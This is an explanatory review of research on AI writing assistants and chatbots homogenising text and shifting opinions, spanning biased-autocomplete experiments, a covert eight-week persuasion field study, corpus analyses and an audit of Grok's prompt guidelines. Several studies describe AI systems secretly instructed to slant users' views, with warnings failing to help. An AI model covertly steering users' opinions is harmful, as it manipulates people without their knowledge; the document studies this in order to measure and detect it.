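Randomised experiments give the best evidence that AI help can make people's writing more alike, because they rule out the possibility that similar people chose to use it. But most of that evidence concerns stories, product pitches and ideas. The money essay is the closest task to a public argument, and its main result depends on how people chose to use the AI.

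In these experiments, everyone answers the same question, usually with the same model. In public life, people pick their own subjects and use different products, so their writing should vary more. But some political writing resembles the experiments. When a government agency asks the public to comment on a proposed rule, thousands of people respond to one document, and many could paste it into the same few chatbots.

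A paid participant in a ten-minute writing task also has different motives from a parent fighting the closure of a local school. The parent may add details a chatbot wouldn't have, such as the length of the walk to the next school. Originality matters to a newspaper columnist, but a campaign may want 10,000 letters that make the same demand, and organisers were handing out form letters long before chatbots existed.

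The participants also wrote alone, usually in a single session. They did not read and reply to each other's texts, so the experiments cannot test whether discussion amplifies a bias, as it does in the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues. The finished texts cannot show whether writing with AI changed the participants' own opinions.

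## Experiments on whether AI help changes what people believe

Researchers test whether AI help changes opinions as well as texts by asking people what they think after they finish writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an influential early experiment of this kind, in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

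In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose AI assistant favoured it. The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. The views expressed in the posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so the assistants seem to have changed what people wrote more than what they believed.

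### Half a point from a biased autocomplete

Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total, registering their plans in advance. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

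In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could press Tab to accept them. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. The survey that followed included unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

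On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

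Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for participants' opinions weeks before the experiment, so they could show that AI users moved towards the assistant's side while the control group did not. Jakesch and colleagues had asked participants only afterwards what they used to think, and the assistant had slightly shifted even those recollections.

Warning people that the assistant was biased made no difference, whether they were told before they wrote or straight afterwards. The researchers had expected warnings to help, because similar ones have worked against misinformation, but "nothing helped", one of them, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

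The failed warnings don't prove that the AI bypassed people's judgement. Some participants may have noticed the slant, considered the argument about the Eighth Amendment and found it a good one, just as a defence lawyer can convince jurors who know the lawyer is arguing for one side. Either way, a warning that doesn't reduce the effect is a poor safeguard.

Roughly 30% of the AI users in the first experiment accepted none of the assistant's words, yet their opinions shifted too. Because these people chose not to accept any suggestions, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing all AI users with it. The most likely bias, though, would make the effect look smaller. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started out further from its position than average.

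### Do writers persuade themselves?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that people persuade themselves by writing. Earlier psychology research had found that getting people to express a view can move them towards it, and Williams-Ceci described three possible reasons to Dolan. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe and adjust the belief to match. In self-perception, they infer what they think from what they wrote, as an outside observer would. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, so those arguments are the easiest to recall when people take the survey.

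The main evidence for self-persuasion is that people who only read a fixed list of the arguments changed their views less than people who wrote with autocomplete. But people saw the list only once, before they began, and it was not tied to the sentence they were writing. The autocomplete suggestions kept appearing during pauses, when the writer was deciding what to say next. This better timing could explain the larger effect even if writing the arguments themselves had no effect on people.

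Self-persuasion may still apply to the people who accepted no suggestions, even though they wrote every word of their essays themselves. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. They found that rejected suggestions still gave writers ideas. One participant said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the AI. Someone could therefore reject every suggestion and still write an essay that favoured the AI's position.

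The suggestions also took up participants' attention. AI users accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds, compared with 72 seconds when suggestions were simulated for the unaided sessions. The difference implies that AI users spent about 40 extra seconds reading and judging the suggestions. When the assistant praised social media, two participants who disagreed wrote rebuttals, so the suggestions determined the point they addressed without changing their position.

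None of this identifies the mechanism, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to. A cleaner test would have some people watch a recording of another person's session, so that they saw the same suggestions but wrote nothing. If their views shifted as much as the writers' did, writing would not be the cause.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Everyday chatbot use offers fewer chances to influence political views than helping someone write an essay about the death penalty. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot could influence those views during everyday use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks.

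After four weeks, the researchers randomly split 3,160 of these people into groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot now had hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. Whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject, it was supposed to add a sentence or two against the user's view of the policy. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks. At the end, 632 of those people had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view at length, while the others chatted about autumn.

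The eight-week covert campaign moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.49. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum, the covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21.

The covert version often had no natural chance to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a policy that comes up easily. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then gave everyone in the study an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, but by the end 40% of the covert group had still never seen a mention.

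The covert campaign was not completely hidden. Its users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Both differences were a little over a tenth of a point. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing customers, and outsiders could catch it by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers had changed.

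However, the experiment tested only a change to the system prompt. Velez and colleagues note that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive, and that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

### Why one effect is ten times the other

"Half a point" and "1 percentage point" are different units, so the results need a common scale before anyone can compare them.

| | Points on a five-point scale | Standard deviations | Percentage points in an imaginary vote |
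|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one essay with biased autocomplete | almost 0.5 | | |
| One overtly persuasive conversation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.05 | 0.034 | 1 |

Biased autocomplete had about the same effect as open persuasion, and the covert campaign had about a tenth of that effect. The choice of scale doesn't explain this gap. The topics and questions differed, though, so the match between the top two rows is partly luck.

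Some of the difference arose because not everyone saw the chatbot argue its assigned side. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who did by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people they reached was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the original figure but about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

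The effect's fading over time probably explains some more of the difference between the studies. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people just after they had written, whereas a user of the covert chatbot might have seen its last remark weeks before the final survey. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed people who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of that survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers caution that these people were not a random group.

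Nobody knows how long the half-point shift from autocomplete lasts, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up at four weeks because the covert effect was so small, so it is also unknown how long their 21-point shift lasts.

Other experiments suggest that the effects of open persuasion by AI weaken over time but do not disappear. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots moved American voters two to four points towards the candidate they opposed, and that the effect was weaker but still evident a month later. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident, even when researchers had instructed the AI to strengthen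 the person's view.

The typical covert conversation also had fewer words about basic income, with 54 in the sentences that named it, compared with 212 in the typical overt conversation. Repeating these short remarks across more conversations did not seem to make them more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third predicted to give the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

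Attention to the topic may matter more than repetition. Before the main experiment, the same researchers paid some users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar discreet instruction, this time to present social media favourably. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert campaign. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10. The topic was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

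Writing an essay isn't necessary for a large shift, because the overt conversation produced one without it, though people did type replies rather than just read. The two studies are consistent if opinions move when someone spends several minutes on an issue and one side supplies most of the material. In that case, passing remarks in a chat about holiday budgets are a minor concern. The greater risk comes when people write with an AI about a public question, such as in a letter to a politician or a comment on a proposed rule.

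### Learning a bias from repeated judgements

Repetition did have a clear effect in simpler tasks, where the AI gave no arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

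The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers were pure noise except that 53 in 100 were "sad", the most accurate strategy would be to predict "sad" every time, which would be right 53% of the time instead of the 50% expected from random guessing. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with that split, it answered "sad" every time, but the bias stayed at 3 points when they trained it on accurate answers with the same split. Preference tuning can exaggerate a near-even split among raters in much the same way.

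New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the biased network's answer after each judgement. The share of their own first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% beforehand to 61% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such increase.

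The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased algorithm shifted their estimates toward its bias. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

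These are snap judgements with right answers, and people have little reason to defend a view about a crowd of faces. Opinions on the death penalty are tied to reasons and loyalties that should make them harder to change. The "feedback loop" in the face experiment also ran only once, from people to a network to new people. Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the more biased answers or test whether the bias lasted.

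### AI that nobody told to persuade

All of the writing assistants above had secret instructions to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong manipulation to explore how far a model could influence its users, and 86% of the full sentences their model suggested supported the assigned side. These results show what a company or government could do with a writing tool, but they aren't estimates of how Gmail or ChatGPT affects its users now.

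Glickman and Sharot tested one ordinary product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. Participants looked at some of these images and then picked who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people of different races and sexes. They chose the White man 38% of the time, up from 32% before they saw the images. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

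The evidence on political conversations is mixed. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The models weren't told to persuade anyone, but all three leaned towards Biden. A control group of 240 other voters wrote about similar questions without AI. After five exchanges, support for Biden on a 0-to-100 scale was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher among the AI users than in the control group, depending on the model. Almost all of the shift came from Trump supporters and undecided voters, partly because many Biden supporters were already at 100.

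Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such effect when people discussed a policy issue with a model that had not been told to take a side. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter. Telling the model to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with the uninstructed conversations.

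The two studies asked about different things. Potter and colleagues had people compare two candidates, and the models consistently favoured one of them. A model discussing a single policy may give arguments on both sides, which would make it less likely to change people's views. Together, the studies suggest that one political conversation with an ordinary chatbot shifts people's views by between zero and about two points.

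Neither study tested a writing assistant, so the effect of ordinary autocomplete on opinions remains unmeasured. Tsirtsis and colleagues found biases in AI edits that an assistant could pass on to its users, and their simulations show how discussion could amplify those biases. But an assistant with a slight bias on some issues should change people's opinions less than one built to argue.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions of AI-run propaganda campaigns, because somebody would probably notice them. It is a weaker challenge to the concern that a small lean in an AI system's default output shifts opinion, because nobody would detect that shift without a control group.

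### When agreement is the aim

Some AI systems are meant to bring people's views together. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people can reach agreement through free and equal discussion. Tessler and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

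Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a political question. A language model uses these opinions to draft several possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, which the system uses to revise it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Participants' views often moved closer together. The successful statements included points from dissenters while respecting the majority's position.

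If homogenisation means only a fall in variety, this counts as homogenisation, and so does the agreement reached in any successful negotiation. An objection to AI-driven homogenisation therefore has to be about how people came to agree.

The freedom to reject suggestions doesn't work as a dividing line, because people who rejected every suggestion from the biased autocomplete still shifted their views. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one participant denied being influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Disclosure doesn't work as a dividing line either, because people's views shifted just as far when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

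Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A hidden instruction counts as manipulation under this distinction, but the distinction is less useful for judging an assistant whose slant everyone knows about and whose arguments are sound, even if that assistant is helping millions of people write about the same issue.

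A better question is what determines the views people end up with. With the biased autocomplete, the researchers chose which view to promote, and reversing their instruction would have reversed the shift. With the Habermas Machine, the outcome is supposed to depend on what the group's members wrote. Researchers could check this by giving the same opinions and criticisms to mediators built on different models. If the group statement changed substantially with the model, some of the "common ground" would be coming from the developer.

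It also matters whether people agree on a policy or on the reasons for it. The five people in the earlier example, whose views on self-driving cars ran from strongly against to fairly favourable, might all accept a statement that supports trials on a few marked routes, with every accident made public. The strongest opponent might sign because accidents would be reported, and the keenest supporter because the trials could start. They would share a policy but still hold five different views of the cars. If an assistant had instead led all five to give the same reason for the trials, the group would have lost arguments it may need when the first accident is reported.

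## Evidence from published text since ChatGPT

Published text lets researchers study AI's effect on writing that people chose to share, rather than writing done for an experiment. But researchers didn't randomly assign these writers to use AI or go without it, so most studies compare text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with text from after it.

### Stories, local news and research abstracts

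Zhivar Sourati, one of the three researchers who proposed the homogenisation thesis, also led a large test of it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports three linked studies of more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The first study followed three kinds of writing from January 2018 onwards: 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers.

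The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the number of different words it contained and the distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each score across texts and averaged the five variances. A lower average means that people wrote at more similar levels of complexity.

They then fitted an interrupted time series, a method that extends the earlier trend and tests whether the later figures depart from it:

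variance = starting level + trend × months elapsed + jump (after launch only) + bend × months since launch

The jump measures a sudden change at launch, and the bend measures a gradual one. Suppose variance had been falling by one point a month and stood at 100 when ChatGPT came out. If that trend continued, variance would be 88 a year later. A steady fall to 76 would mean it was now declining twice as fast.

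| | Trend before launch | Jump at launch | Trend after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large drop | Falling, but the change is barely significant |
| Research abstracts | Already falling | None detected | Falling almost three times as fast |

Only Patch had a sudden drop, and AI is a doubtful explanation for it because few local reporters could have taken up a new chatbot within weeks. The Patch data also end in November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's launch. The gradual declines on Reddit and in the abstracts fit the slow spread of a new tool better. Average complexity rose over the same period, so the texts became more elaborate as well as more alike.

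### Estimating how much of the text AI wrote

To connect these declines to AI, Sourati and colleagues ran the texts through an AI detector called Binoculars. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because AI writing tends to contain fewer surprising words. In earlier benchmark tests, it identified more than 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones.

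Researchers can use two such rates to correct a raw count:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of texts. If it detects 95% of AI writing and wrongly flags 1% of human writing, the true share of AI texts is (12 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 12%. If it detects only half of AI writing, the true share is (12 − 1) / (50 − 1), or about 22%. The detection rate is hardest to know for text that a person and a model wrote together. Most people use these tools that way, and nobody has systematically tested Binoculars on such text.

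Estimates for the whole web also differ widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which corrects for detectors' errors in each language and type of site, estimates that nearly 25% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing or heavy editing on 10% of English pages a month earlier. The larger study also found that AI text was most common on the pages least central to the web's network of links, so counting pages may overstate how much AI writing people read.

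Sourati and colleagues used monthly estimates of AI use to test whether a rise in AI text tended to come before a fall in variety. The Granger test they used checks whether past AI use improves a forecast of variance that already uses past variance. Past AI use improved the forecast for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 usable months of data. The detector and some of the complexity measures also overlap, since both depend on how predictable a text is. The researchers reduced this overlap by comparing the amount of AI text with the variance of complexity instead of its level.

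### When the writers change

Passing a Granger test does not show that AI caused the decline, because something else could have driven both series. The baseline years include the pandemic, for instance, and a forum's rules or a website's budget can change in any month.

A changing mix of authors is harder to rule out. Suppose beginners write half the stories on a forum and veterans write the other half. The beginners' stories average 40 on a complexity scale, the veterans' average 60, and the variance within each group is 25. The variance for the whole forum is then 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20² = 125. If most of the beginners leave, and those who remain write only a fifth of the stories, the variance falls 29%, to 25 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 20² = 89, even though nobody has changed how they write.

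AI could itself cause such a change if beginners stopped posting because they preferred writing stories with a chatbot. Teaching people to keep their own voice when they edit would not reverse that effect. Following the same writers over time would separate the two explanations. A comparison group without access to AI would help rule out other events as causes, but such a group is hard to find after 2022.

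### What polishing keeps and what it removes

Rewriting old texts avoids the problem because the writers and subjects stay the same. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them. The paper's headline figure, a 21–50% drop in the variance of writing complexity, comes from this test, not from text published since ChatGPT. It describes what would happen if every writer had a model polish their draft and kept every change.

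Ten of the 12 main combinations of model, instruction and source reduced the variance significantly, but Llama's corrections to syntax and grammar made the abstracts more varied.

The rewritten texts mostly kept the content of the originals. Embedding similarity to the original was above 0.95 for 87% of them, and four of the researchers judged 20 pairs to be almost the same in meaning. This is good evidence that the subject and main events did not change, but weaker evidence about the conclusions, since reversing a single comparison, as Claude Haiku did in a student's essay on self-driving cars, may hardly affect a similarity score.

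The second study tested whether polished text still contained clues about its author. The researchers trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their original writing, then tested them on the polished versions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when a classifier finds most members of a group and rarely mislabels others as members. The last column compares each drop in score with the classifier's margin over random guessing on the original text.

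| Trait | Original text | Polished text | Random guessing | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 36% |

After polishing, the classifiers were more likely to mislabel authors as older, male or Democratic. These results come from a collection of US Congress speeches going back to the 1870s, so part of what the models removed may have been the language of another era. A classifier retrained on polished text might also recover some of the clues, as Chen and Chen found for hostility.

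The third study examined which words accounted for the loss. In the original texts, men used fewer negative emotion words than women, and polishing largely erased that difference. The link between religious words and a concern for moral purity remained intact. Some of the other links counted as lost had barely weakened. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant.

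Whether the loss is harmful depends on who is reading. It is harder for a psychologist to spot early signs of depression in a patient's messages, but also harder for an employer to guess an applicant's age.

### The words that AI favours

Counting words is simpler than measuring complexity, and it works in many languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) began by identifying the words that AI overuses. GPT-4.1 mini was given the first half of each of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and wrote the second half. In English, some form of "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's second halves, compared with 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

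Juzek then tracked how often news text used the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The increase was 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian, but the overused words became less common in eight languages, including Persian, Japanese and Korean.

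The mix of news sites behind these sentences also changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this because the data don't identify the source of each sentence. Some of the words had been slowly becoming more common before 2022, which suggests that AI sped up an existing trend. The counts can't distinguish AI-written sentences from those of journalists who had picked up the words by reading, a difference that matters to a newsroom that bans AI but doesn't change what readers see.

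Using a few words more often is closer to slant than to homogenisation, and a word that almost nobody used before can add variety at first. Juzek cautions that the results do not show languages becoming more alike overall.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, seems to contradict the thesis that AI homogenises writing. One measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%, and the mix of long and short sentences hardly changed. Only the measure of shared phrasing supported the thesis. In 2021–2025, shared four-word sequences were about a tenth more common than in the previous decade. The study suggests that authors adopt AI unevenly and edit its output.

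These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the vocabulary measures describe the range of words *within* a text, while the variance that Sourati and colleagues tracked describes differences *between* texts. If every author moves from a plain vocabulary to the same rich one, each text uses a wider range of words, but the texts differ less from one another. The rise in shared phrases at the conference fits that pattern, although it is small.

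### Peer reviews that AI wrote

A change in peer reviews can affect which research gets published. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A detection tool had classed 21% of the conference's 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, even though the conference banned reviewers from using AI to write them. The researchers picked about 9,000 papers that each had one review apparently written entirely by a person and one apparently written entirely by AI. They compared reviews of the same paper so that differences between papers couldn't explain the results.

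The AI-written reviews used different criteria from the human ones. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise it, and 32% more likely to discuss the relevance of the research. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention scalability. They also gave higher scores. The abstract reports a difference of one point, but the averages in the results, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.3.

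The reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those who broke the ban may differ from the rest. A reviewer short of time might both hand the job to a chatbot and score generously. This could explain the 0.3-point gap more easily than it could explain the change in criteria, which is large and resembles a checklist that a model could apply to any paper. Some scientists would welcome more attention to reproducibility. The concern is that a few companies' models would set a field's priorities without anyone in the field having chosen them.

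### Has the range of opinions narrowed?

Writing style is a poor measure of opinion because two people can use the same phrases to defend opposite policies, and one person can make the same point in plain or elaborate prose. A few studies outside the laboratory have tried to measure opinions, or at least something closer to opinions than style is.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers scored each comment by how closely its wording matched that of liberal or conservative speeches in the 2021 Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical partisan into the most extreme 30% of their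 side. Comments also became less hostile.

This is the opposite of homogenisation, at least between the two camps. Wang and colleagues traced it to comments that seemed to be AI-assisted, which tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced the shared view in replies to someone on the same side and softened the disagreement in replies to an opponent. The reinforcement was much stronger, so the two sides moved further apart overall. The shift was concentrated among infrequent commenters, whose writing also showed the clearest signs of AI.

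However, Wang and colleagues inferred AI use from features such as length and predictability, and they measured wording instead of positions. A user who once wrote "let people see a doctor" might now post a polished line about expanding access to affordable care. The new version would sound more like a party's speech even though the user still wants the same thing. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that AI help made writers seem more extreme to readers. The 2022 midterm elections also took place just before ChatGPT's release, but Wang and colleagues ran several checks that make the elections an unlikely cause.

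Other field studies point towards narrowing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examined people's messages to chatbots and found that the variety of concepts fell after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. New versions may also attract different users or tasks, which could explain the drop, and a request for help with a spreadsheet reveals little about anyone's beliefs. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that petitions on Change.org became more alike after the company added an AI writing tool, but did no better. Similar petitions can still make different demands.

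According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), records of everyday chatbot use are more realistic than laboratory tasks, but they aren't designed to reveal causes. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues avoids that weakness. Their covert chatbot argued against each user's own view of basic income, so if it had been persuasive, supporters and opponents would have moved closer together, but their views barely changed. However, the experiment covered only one policy over eight weeks, and the researchers did not measure the variety of people's reasons.

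No study has yet settled whether AI has narrowed the range of opinions people hold. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which surveyed 2,499 adults about using AI for political information, says that evidence of effects on political beliefs is "hard to come by". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will struggle to change public opinion durably, partly because most people will keep consuming little political news. This is a reasonable forecast, but testing it would require surveying the same people repeatedly about their views and reasons, and comparing people whose access to AI differed for reasons unrelated to politics.

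### Asking Grok to settle an argument

People also bring AI into political arguments openly. On X, anyone can tag Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, and it replies publicly in the thread. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 182,707 of these threads from March to early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts.

The most common topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. Users often asked Grok for a verdict. One asked it to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok picked Peter Obi, citing a "cleaner record". Another asked about the side effects of a vaccine preservative, and then whether the US public health agency Grok had used as its source was reliable.

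The dataset shows that people use a chatbot as a referee, but not how often they do so across X, because the researchers started with Grok's replies and worked back to the threads. Controversial threads may be over-represented. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, describes this use as widespread but shallow.

The dataset provides even less evidence about influence. Within the same thread, Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that users treat Grok as a tool of low social standing. But a post can go unanswered because everyone ignored it or because it ended the argument, and likes don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. To measure influence, researchers would have to survey readers before and after they saw a verdict, preferably hiding Grok's reply from some of them at random.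 Until then, the clearest risk is that one company writes the instructions behind every verdict and can change them all at once.

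## Cases in which a developer's choice changed what a system said

xAI, the company behind Grok, publishes many of the chatbot's instructions, so researchers can delete one line at a time and measure what changes. Few links between an AI system's output and somebody's decision are that well established. In other cases from 2025, the evidence is a company's account of its own mistake, a match with a government's rules, or just the date on which a chatbot's behaviour changed.

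### The audit of "Explain this post"

X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok gives three short bullet points of background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how the feature handles abortion. They reused 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life Twitter posts from their editing tests, all still online and each from a different account. They put each post's address into the prompt template that X had published for the feature and sent the prompt to Grok five times, with web search turned on. This produced 1,170 claims (78 posts × 5 runs × 3 bullet points), which another model, GPT-5.4, labelled as favouring abortion, opposing it or neutral.

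When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. When it was pro-life, most of the claims supported the writer's side and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarised the difference as a support bias:

support bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

P stands for probability, so the score is 0 if Grok backs both sides equally often. The estimate was 0.24, and the researchers' statistical model gave a 95% chance that the true value lay between 0.09 and 0.38. Grok was also slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice posts than pro-life ones, with a difference of 0.04.

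The template has four guidelines for a good answer. They include giving relevant and surprising context, not stating the obvious, and using scientific evidence. The third guideline in the list reads: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." "Based" is internet slang that praises someone for saying what they think regardless of who objects.

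Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran an ablation, repeating the whole procedure four times and leaving out a different guideline each time. Adding the "based" guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20 and the tendency to contradict pro-choice posts by 0.05. Without it, neither bias was distinguishable from zero. No other guideline significantly increased both. The guideline on relevant context made Grok's claims more neutral, and the one on scientific evidence made Grok take sides more often.

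### Why deleting a line is good evidence

The results changed when one guideline was removed, even though the posts, model and judge stayed the same. On its own, the 0.24 figure could mean that the pro-life posts in the sample happened to mention events that were easier to document, or that GPT-5.4 is quick to label a claim as pro-life, but neither would explain that change. Removing the other guidelines had different effects, so the change wasn't simply a reaction to a shorter prompt. Grok's answers vary from run to run, but the five repetitions make it less likely that one odd batch produced the result.

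This is much stronger evidence than Grok's leaning one way and its owner's having political opinions. But it is evidence about the guideline as a whole, which calls for truth, objectivity, "based" insights and a challenge to mainstream narratives. Nobody has tested those phrases separately. Grok may have treated the pro-choice view as the mainstream narrative and looked for material against it. If so, the same guideline could push in another direction on a topic where Grok treats the mainstream view as conservative. The audit covered only abortion, so this remains a guess.

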